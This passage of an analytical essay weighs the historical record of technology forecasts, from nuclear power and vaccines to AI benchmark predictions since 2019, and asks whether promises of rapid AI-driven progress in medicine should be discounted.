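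Work on an HIV vaccine began without that preparation. In April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the American health secretary, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. More than forty years later, no vaccine has been approved, though companies have run large trials, because HIV mutates quickly and persists inside the immune cells that should fight it.

Even for COVID-19, vaccine deployment started late. American officials aimed to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December 2020, but fewer than 3 million had received a first dose by then.

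### Scoring whole collections of forecasts

Researchers can avoid much of the selection problem by scoring every forecast in a book or set of reports, including the forgotten ones. Richard Albright did this with Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations. Their forecasts about computers and communications did much better than the others, which he attributed mainly to the long, steady improvement in the cost and performance of electronics, a trend forecasters could extend.

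Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti found a similar split in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They scored 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020 and judged their overall accuracy "quite high". Forecasts about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than those about weapons and other technologies with physical effects.

*An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (Shannon Fye and colleagues, 2013) scored a few hundred forecasts from many sources. Events came later than forecast about as often as they came earlier, so the forecasters were not generally too optimistic about timing. Numerical methods such as trend extrapolation gave the most accurate dates, while experts were better at predicting whether something would happen at all.

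Muehlhauser doubts that such reviews can establish much. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so a reviewer can't tell a confident mistake from a long shot. The difficulty of the forecasts is also hard to judge, because most of the old exercises offer no simple forecasting method to compare them with.

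Scoring rules can also cause a good forecast to be marked wrong. Open Philanthropy paid for a follow-up to the work of Fye and colleagues that covered at least 400 long-range forecasts. Its scorers treated each forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, and counted it as a success if the date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. Someone had predicted in 1978 that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call a good forecast. The scorers marked it wrong because the share had already reached 55% in 1985, five years early.

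Reviews of individual futurists have produced very different results. In 2022 Arb Research, a consultancy, scored predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Excluding ambiguous predictions, it judged 44% of Asimov's correct, 47% of Clarke's and 32% of Heinlein's. Holden Karnofsky, who had commissioned the work, concluded that the record of futurists seemed fine. The programmer Dan Luu reviewed a different group later that year and was much less impressed. He gave the inventor Ray Kurzweil a score of about 7%, and thought Arb's scoring was too generous.

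The two reviews covered different people, but a difference in scoring strictness alone can produce a large gap. If 20 of 100 predictions are clearly right, 30 clearly wrong and 50 vague, a scorer who drops the vague ones reports 40% accuracy, one who counts them as wrong reports 20%, and one who counts them as right reports 70%.

The best-designed evidence on experts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked specialists for probabilities on political and economic questions with fixed answers. Muehlhauser went back to the scores and found that accuracy fell less over time than he had expected, although Tetlock is often cited for the claim that it falls towards chance after about five years. The experts' probabilities were off by about 15 percentage points on average for events one or two years away, and by about 16 for events mostly three to five years away. When Tetlock published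 his results in 2005, he had hardly any for ten years or more.

### Experts who expected too little

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, said in September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Fermi's reactor ran nine years later. Rutherford was right that the method he knew, firing particles at atoms one at a time, used far more energy than it released, but he wrongly assumed that no other method could do better.

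This example is also hand-picked, and people like to retell it because the expert was so eminent. *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition* (Jing Meng and colleagues, 2021) offers broader evidence. It compares experts' earlier forecasts of what six energy technologies would cost in 2019 with forecasts from simple models that extend past trends. The models came closer for five of the six. In almost every case, including solar panels, both sets of forecasts underestimated how fast costs would fall.

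Extrapolating from trends can produce wrong forecasts, as it did in 1974, when nuclear forecasts assumed that electricity demand would keep growing. But it seems to work well for small, mass-produced technologies whose costs have been falling for decades.

### AI forecasts since 2019: scores on tests

Recent AI forecasts are easier to score than those of the 1960s because many forecasters gave numbers, dates and probabilities. Most of the questions they answered concern benchmarks, standard sets of test problems for AI systems.

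In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting website Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored the forecasts on the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks, and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts as a whole were neither too fast nor too slow.

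Those overestimates may not mean much, because one of the measures of computing power covered the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations rather than AI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that two well-known models of when advanced AI will arrive, by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, underestimated how fast effective compute would grow. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips.

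In the summer of 2022, Katja Grace asked about 740 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the answers a year later and counted nine milestones that had come earlier than the median forecast and none that had come late. No milestone could have been late by then, because the earliest median forecast was for 2024. Three of the nine had been reached before the survey began.

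Five other forecasts are harder to explain away. ChatGPT reached those milestones about three months after the survey closed, although the researchers' median forecasts had been four to ten years. The 2016 survey had looked very accurate, with as many milestones reached early as late. Alexander suspects that respondents partly choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever the current date. The typical forecast moved back by three years between the two surveys, which were six years apart.

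Tournaments with a fixed closing date avoid the problem of grading too soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers a 2022 contest among 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on other questions. So far, 38 of the contest's 172 questions have answers. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests, and specialists had given 24.6%. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3% probability, and specialists 8.6%.

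The same people expected too much of climate technology. Superforecasters thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists said $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. So the participants can't simply have been cautious about technology. Their individual forecasts were also no more accurate than two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

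More recent forecasts have also been too slow. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the best system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set has only 15 problems, though, so the median forecast for 2026 amounted to about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 gave five.

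People who already expected fast progress did better. At the start of 2025 the website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of that year from 421 people, half of whom thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
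|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |

The only overestimate was for SWE-bench Verified, and faulty problems in the benchmark may explain it, although Epoch AI doubted that they had held scores down. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in February 2026 and found that at least 59% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. With about 82 such problems, a system that solves everything correctly would score below 84% unless it had seen the expected answers.

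Todd (2026), the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reached the broadest conclusion in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He compared forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own, with what happened. He had predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and systems reached 94% that September. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Heads of AI companies were the main exception, and what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

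Todd also cites a survey from December 2024 in which the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to check the proof. Todd picked the forecasts himself, and some of his deadlines haven't passed, so his tally has the same bias towards early arrivals as Alexander's. That bias can't explain a result that came almost thirty years ahead of the forecast, if the proof is right.

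### AI forecasts since 2019: work, money and public opinion

Forecasts of what AI would do outside tests have a mixed record. The largest underestimate was of revenue. The 421 forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They had started from an outdated total of $4.7 billion, when the correct one was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI points out that even from the correct total, the fastest growth most of them had in mind would have given only $19.2 billion.

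The forecasters made the opposite mistake about public opinion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%, but only about 0.6% did. Many were surprised when OpenAI raised its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological or chemical weapons. The median forecaster had given this a 30% chance. The outcome depended partly on a company's decision, so it doesn't purely measure what the models could do.

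Large effects on employment and economic output had not appeared by October 2026. According to Todd, most forecasters had not expected them so soon.

In April 2025, AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress. Its own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimates that progress on the things it could measure ran at about 65% of the speed in the scenario. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but the company's market value and the extent to which AI speeds up AI research were behind it. By October 2026, Todd put the overall pace at 70 to 90% of the scenario's.

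Planned Obsolescence's blog post *hurtling through 2026* (2026) illustrates how uneven progress has been. In January its author named tasks that AI would probably or possibly manage by the end of the year. In August she thought milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics far ahead. But she had also given an 80% chance that AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, from the invitations to the cake, and she could find no clear case of it. AI planning a whole wedding still looked a long way off. She had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and admits that those tend to be easier for AI.

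Measurements inside AI companies suggest a wide gap between tests and ordinary work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. In its tests, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed four-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), looked at what OpenAI and Google reported about their own staff's use of AI. He found 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, about 16 minutes at OpenAI.

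Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 to 41 times as long. Part of the gap comes from who is timed, because a specialist may finish one of METR's tasks up to ten times as fast as a generally skilled programmer. Even a tenfold difference would leave the estimates three to four times too long. Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* forecast was more than 100 times too long, so a forecast can underestimate progress on tests while greatly overestimating progress on the work those tests are supposed to represent.

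People who forecast the short term well may not be better than others at forecasting the long term. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their views on the risks humanity faces by 2100. Its next group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will agree by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and specialists at 9%.

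## Whether today's AI claims belong in the same class

People who doubt today's claims about AI often point out that they have heard similar promises before. Spelled out, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Promises of decades of progress in a few years have usually come true late or not at all.
2. The cases people know about are a fair sample of such promises.
3. AI shares the features that caused the delays.
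4. We should therefore discount the dates that people promise for AI.

The record is bad for promises about prices, widespread use and health, but better for technical milestones, at least when scientists already understood the principles, as they did before the Moon landing. Nobody has shown that the known cases are a fair sample, and people remember failures more easily than successes. That matters less if AI shares the features that caused the earlier delays. Someone who knows why reactors stayed expensive can check whether the same cause affects AI, however many other promises people kept.

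### Forecasting from a class of past cases

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was helping write a textbook on decision-making for Israeli schools. Everyone on the team, including the curriculum expert Seymour Fox, expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman asked Fox how long similar teams had taken. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, by which time the education ministry had lost interest.

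Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky proposed a remedy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1979). A forecaster should look up how a class of similar cases turned out, make a separate estimate for the case at hand, and then move that estimate towards the class average:

corrected forecast = class average + r × (own forecast − class average)

Here r is the correlation between past forecasts of this kind and their results. If r is 1, the corrected forecast equals the original one, and if r is 0, it equals the average. For the textbook, the average was about 8.5 years and the team's forecast was 2 years. If r were 0.2, a value made up for illustration, the corrected forecast would be 7.2 years.

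The formula leaves out the 40% of teams that never finished, because they have no completion time to average. The same problem arises with molecular assemblers, so anyone who corrects a predicted date this way needs a separate estimate of the chance that the event never happens.

Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure for large projects, called reference class forecasting. An early use was for a tram line in Edinburgh, which its promoters expected to cost £320 million. Flyvbjerg's comparison with earlier rail projects suggested that £400 million would be enough in four cases out of five. The line opened in 2014, shorter than planned, and cost £776 million. The class forecast was better than the promoters' estimate but still far too low.

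### Which class to choose

Flyvbjerg could compare a tram line with dozens of other rail projects. AI has no such obvious class, and the choice largely determines the forecast:

| Class | What its record suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Famous promises of rapid progress | Lower prices and better health come late, if at all | People remember these cases because they disappointed |
| General-purpose technologies, such as electricity | Very large effects, after decades | Electricity could not do research |
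| Forecasts about AI since 2019 | Progress on tests is faster than expected | Few of the forecasts concern benefits |
| The beginnings of farming and industry | Economic growth speeds up many times over | There are only two cases |

In *The Boring Truth About AI*, published by Project Syndicate, Amar Bhidé groups AI with technologies that evolved slowly, "from telephony to vaccines". The economist Robin Hanson has instead compared it to the beginnings of farming and industry. By his estimates, the world economy took about a thousand years to double in the farming era and now takes about 15. Both comparisons are reasonable, but Hanson's implies much faster change.

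Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, groups claims by forecaster instead of by technology. As a journalist in 2015, he thought that people who worried about AI were wasting their talents on a technology that did not exist. He now takes their predictions much more seriously. One of his examples is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicted in 2024 that companies would invest $520 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026. Matthews puts the likely figure at $650–700 billion.

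He also mentions a group with a much worse record, the Extropians, 1990s futurists with high hopes for technology. This exception is more awkward than he allows, because several people later known for warning about AI, including Nick Bostrom, took part in the Extropians' online discussions. Whether "the AI people" have been right a lot therefore depends on whether one counts what some of them and their friends expected thirty years ago.

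A claim like Dario Amodei's also contains several forecasts, which may belong in different classes. Recent AI forecasts are the best guide to how soon a model will pass a given test. The history of drug development is a better guide to how long a new drug will take to reach patients, even if AI designed the drug.

### Amodei's limiting factors

Amodei doesn't expect intelligence to remove every delay. He borrows an idea from economics: an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. In the same way, he asks what becomes scarce once intelligence is plentiful, and lists five factors. The earlier technologies ran into most of them:

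| Factor | Amodei's example | Similar obstacle in an earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals | Trials of cystic fibrosis drugs |
| Need for data | Particle physicists short of measurements | Cancer researchers who did not yet know the genes involved |
| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems that nobody can predict far ahead | Diseases influenced by thousands of genetic variants |
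| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements, habits and governments | The American ban on supersonic flight over land |
| Physical laws | Limits on how densely chips can hold transistors | Concorde's sonic boom |

Amodei expects the first four limits to loosen over time. AI might find ways to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals, or help improve the clinical trial system. A reader quoted in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of his essay, thinks he is still too cautious and doubts that anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks are unavoidable. The reader is right to doubt that, but it doesn't show that AI will find a way around them within ten years.

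The list omits cost. Amodei says regulation or misplaced fears held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, though both worked well. But reactor costs rose even under France's stable rules, and no new airline took Concorde even when it was nearly free. If he has misread why those technologies fell short, he may also underestimate how often a working product is too expensive to build or run.

His best evidence that intelligence is scarce is CRISPR, the gene-editing method. Biologists had known about the bacterial sequences behind it since the 1980s, but they took about 25 years to see that the sequences could be used to edit genes. Someone cleverer might have seen this at once. The first CRISPR treatment, Casgevy, reached the market in 2023, about 36 years after researchers first described the sequences and 11 years after they showed how to use them for editing. Without the 25-year delay,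 the whole process would have been about 3.3 times faster. Even that estimate may be too high, because biologists in the 1980s lacked many of the tools that later made the treatment possible.

### Costs outside the part that improves

Free uranium would barely have lowered electricity bills, because fuel was a small part of them. Cheap intelligence could have a similarly limited effect if thinking is only part of the work. Software development is a good test case because AI has already changed it a great deal. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI wrote 29% of the functions (self-contained pieces of a program) in American developers' Python code.

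Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who had been about equally active in the same week a year earlier. Their estimates cover the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone:

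| Measure of output | Compared with working without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The number of commits therefore rose by 180%, but the number of releases rose by only 30%. The likeliest reason is that people still have to review the code, decide what belongs in the product and prepare it for release. The economists summarise this with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. If one stage of the work gives code and human effort equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity), the formula is

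output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Both inputs, code and human work, start at 1. If AI doubles the code and people work as before, output rises by 21%. If AI produces unlimited code, output rises by only 26%.

Demirer and colleagues also studied four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, though unevenly across the marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. A growing share of new apps attracts almost no users. The data are not enough to tell whether these apps are poor or people need time to discover them.

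This study is the best evidence so far that AI's effects shrink before they reach customers, but it leaves out most of the software that companies build for their own use, where AI may save a lot of money without any public release. It also cannot show how long the bottleneck will last. If AI learns to review code reliably, that stage will speed up too.

### Unsolved science

Cancer campaigners set a deadline before anyone knew how a cell becomes cancerous. Nobody knows whether AI companies' methods will lead to powerful AI, or whether powerful AI could then solve the remaining problems in medicine.

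They have much better evidence for the first than Congress had in 1970. The same general approach has kept producing better systems for years, and forecasters have underestimated the results. Mathematics is the most striking case. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs that a computer can check. It warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

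But mathematicians can check a proof without growing cells or recruiting patients, while medical researchers have to wait for both. Amodei answers that AI would be a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, directs laboratory robots and invents new ways of measuring. This would differ from earlier cases such as nuclear power, where reactors didn't help engineers work out how to build them more cheaply. Such an AI would shorten the time between experiments, but not the experiments themselves unless someone finds a faster method.

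His forecast for cancer would require more than his tenfold speed-up. He writes that death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, so most cancer would disappear during this century anyway, and that reductions of 95% or more seem possible. At 2% a year, a 95% reduction takes about 148 years. At 1.4%, the American average since 1991, it takes about 210. Doing it in ten years would require progress 15 to 21 times as fast. Much of the past fall also came from people smoking less, which no laboratory discovery can repeat.

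### Slow later stages

Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The arithmetic supports him. A common rule of thumb for the size of a trial is

patients per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

where d is the drug's average effect divided by the usual spread between patients (the standard deviation). A weak drug with a d of 0.2 needs about 400 patients in each group. A strong one with a d of 0.8 needs only 25. If AI designs much better drugs, researchers could test them in far smaller trials.

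However, smaller trials are not always shorter. A drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease has to be tested on healthy people, and researchers must then wait to see who becomes ill. Trials also have to be large enough to reveal rare side effects, however well the drug works. To have a 95% chance of seeing a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 patients on the drug.

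Amodei thinks a drug could get through the whole process in about a year, as the COVID-19 vaccines did. Researchers could then make several attempts in a row within his 5 to 10 years, whereas at today's pace they could not finish one. But the vaccines had shorter trials because the disease was spreading fast, and governments paid for them in advance, while a typical cancer drug has neither advantage.

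The first drugs that AI helped design have so far followed the bottleneck formula. Rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs, is one of the most advanced. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose both the target and the molecule, and had a candidate by early 2021, after about 18 months instead of the usual several years. The company did not publish trial results showing a possible benefit until June 2025. Patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial had only 71 patients, 18 of them on that dose, so the drug still needs larger trials.

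*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the industry's usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded. The usual rate is about 30%, and at that rate ten drugs would produce four or more successes about 35% of the time by chance. AI may therefore be producing safer molecules, but as of 2024 there was no good evidence that it was better at choosing what to treat with them.

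### Shifting definitions

Nanotechnology officials could declare success because the meaning of "nanotechnology" had widened. The term "AI-designed drug" is already causing a similar problem. In December 2025, the Japanese company Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, had succeeded in two final-stage trials. The companies that discovered it relied heavily on software that simulates the physics of molecules, along with some machine learning. It counts as the first AI-designed drug to pass its final trials only if the term is defined broadly.

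Artificial general intelligence is even easier to redefine. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give an example in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Forecasters on the website Metaculus saw a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which a machine could pass without being able to replace a lawyer.

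Amodei's definitions are better than most. He says powerful AI must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, carry out tasks that take weeks, and run in millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. For medicine, he lists results such as preventing Alzheimer's disease and nearly all natural infections. He warns that the list "will almost certainly prove wrong in the details", which gives him some leeway, but a company could not achieve these results merely by relabelling its products.

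### Extrapolating from demonstrations

Early AI researchers saw a program play draughts and expected general intelligence. Today's demonstrations can mislead people in the same way. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe Google's claim that a team of its agents had built an operating system, reportedly from a single prompt. One success cannot show how often the agents would succeed at similar tasks.

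Even careful tests can fail to predict performance at work. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool meant to warn doctors in American hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors had often done so because they suspected sepsis, so the tool was in effect using their suspicions to make its predictions.

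Today's AI is more general than the AI of the 1950s, though. A draughts program could only play draughts, so its success was no evidence about translation. The same language model can now write code, answer legal questions and solve mathematical problems, so it is much safer to infer that progress on one kind of test will bring progress on another. The large gap between METR's measurements and the reports from OpenAI and Google suggests that it is still doubtful to infer progress at work from progress on tests.

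### The case that AI is different

The strongest reason to expect AI to break the pattern is that it might speed up every stage of the work. Sequencing machines made it easier to find a gene, but they could not design the drug, plan the trial or write the application to regulators. AI can already help with all three. In the bottleneck formula, the stages that stay slow limit the overall gain, so a technology that speeds up every stage could bring much larger gains than sequencing did.

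AI might also speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that, within two to ten years, AI will enter a loop in which each generation builds a better one. It stresses that this requires no sudden jump, since continuous progress can still be dangerously fast. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as giving a chance of 60% or more that AI will be able to do AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

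Software also spreads more easily than reactors. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new model on the day it is ready, and each additional copy costs little. Researchers also test AI systems constantly, so people can see early whether a forecast is going wrong, whereas in 1973 nobody could measure how close the country was to a cure for cancer.

Anthropic has published the most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development. Its paper *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it warrants some caution. Anthropic has not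 found a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

These findings are consistent, because if 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would be only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to remove at least half of the total time. The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is therefore a better argument for a future speed-up than for a present one, and that argument depends on whether the remaining work is as easy to hand over to AI.

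Some writers doubt that the loop of AI improving itself will run away, even if AI does much more of the work. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests a shortage of data could hold it back. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, expects rapid progress for at least a year but argues against a runaway loop. Amodei also expects AI to improve itself, but thinks this will affect the rest of science less than people might imagine, because other limits would remain.

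### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could become as important as electricity, but they expect it to transform the economy over decades because faster invention does little to speed up changes in organisations and laws. They separate four steps: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using those products, and organisations and laws then change to make good use of them.

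In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor find that adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. In an earlier study, they collected about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance. Most used statistical methods that were decades old. Self-driving cars took about twenty years to improve, whereas the program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours, because it could lose millions of games without hurting anyone. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each workplace.

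AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users, not the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve an official tool, but their doctors can open ChatGPT on their phones. The group also disputes the lesson from self-driving cars, arguing that a teenager can learn to drive in 10 or 20 hours, so the years of testing reflect how much data today's systems need, and future systems may need less. This is a good answer about the time needed to learn a skill but a weaker one about the time needed to prove a system safe, because even a perfect driver would have to drive many millions of miles to demonstrate a very low rate of fatal crashes.

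The two sides disagree about how quickly people have adopted AI so far. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. Different doctors were asked different questions, so both figures may be accurate.

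AI use looks more modest when measured in hours instead of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor add that almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on a given day. The AI Futures Project objects that hours are a poor measure of importance, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon.

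Revenue is harder to dismiss, because customers are unlikely to pay so much for something they don't use. In August 2026, Reuters cited a source who put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, more than twice the combined figure for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Adoption by companies has grown more slowly. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same as a year before. A few heavy users, many of them software companies, could explain why revenue has grown so much faster than adoption.

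None of this settles whether AI companies could make a sudden advance out of public view. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts *AI 2027*, in which developers build superintelligence in relative isolation, with Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which progress depends on feedback from users. In a conversation with Narayanan, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra argues that cautious industries determine when AI will have replaced the last job, but that the first drastic effects could come much earlier, from people whom no regulator restrains.

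In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Cotra, Narayanan says what would change his mind. He would find an AI agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding "super convincing", even if it were too slow and expensive to sell. He would also take it as strong evidence if AI companies began to let their systems lead teams, handle purchasing and move large sums of money. Claude's share of research at Anthropic is a step in that direction, but people still supervise the work. In a footnote to the guide, he and Kapoor also admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

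The guide gives another reason to separate the technology from its effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, wrote a forecast of the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say his predictions about its social effects went in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo has conceded the second point.

### A worked update

A forecaster who starts from past cases can still change the estimate as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule gives the method:

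new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the promise comes true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the promise fails. Suppose the claim is that medicine will make a century of progress within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. The numbers that follow are invented. If 2 of 20 similar promises came true on time, the starting probability is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9.

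| Evidence | Chance if the promise will come true | Chance if it will fail | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves very hard mathematical problems | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| AI leads a quarter of one company's research | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| AI increases coding far more than releases | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |

The three ratios multiply to 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 9 and the probability rises from 10% to about 14%. The mathematics is weak evidence here because AI could easily master it without speeding up medicine. Even 14% may be slightly too high, because multiplying the ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, and better models may explain both the mathematics and the research.

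Somebody who chose a different class and started at 40% would reach 50% on the same evidence. The choice of class therefore matters much more in this example than anything that has happened since.

Stronger evidence would bring the two forecasters closer together. Suppose several AI-designed drugs for common diseases passed all their trials within two years, and that this had a 45% chance if the promise will come true and a 5% chance if it will fail. The likelihood ratio would be 9, which would move the more sceptical forecaster from 14% to 60% and the other from 50% to 90%.

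These probabilities are all conditional on powerful AI arriving. If the sceptical forecaster gives it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, today's 14% becomes a 7% chance that it arrives by then and medicine makes a century of progress in the ten years after.
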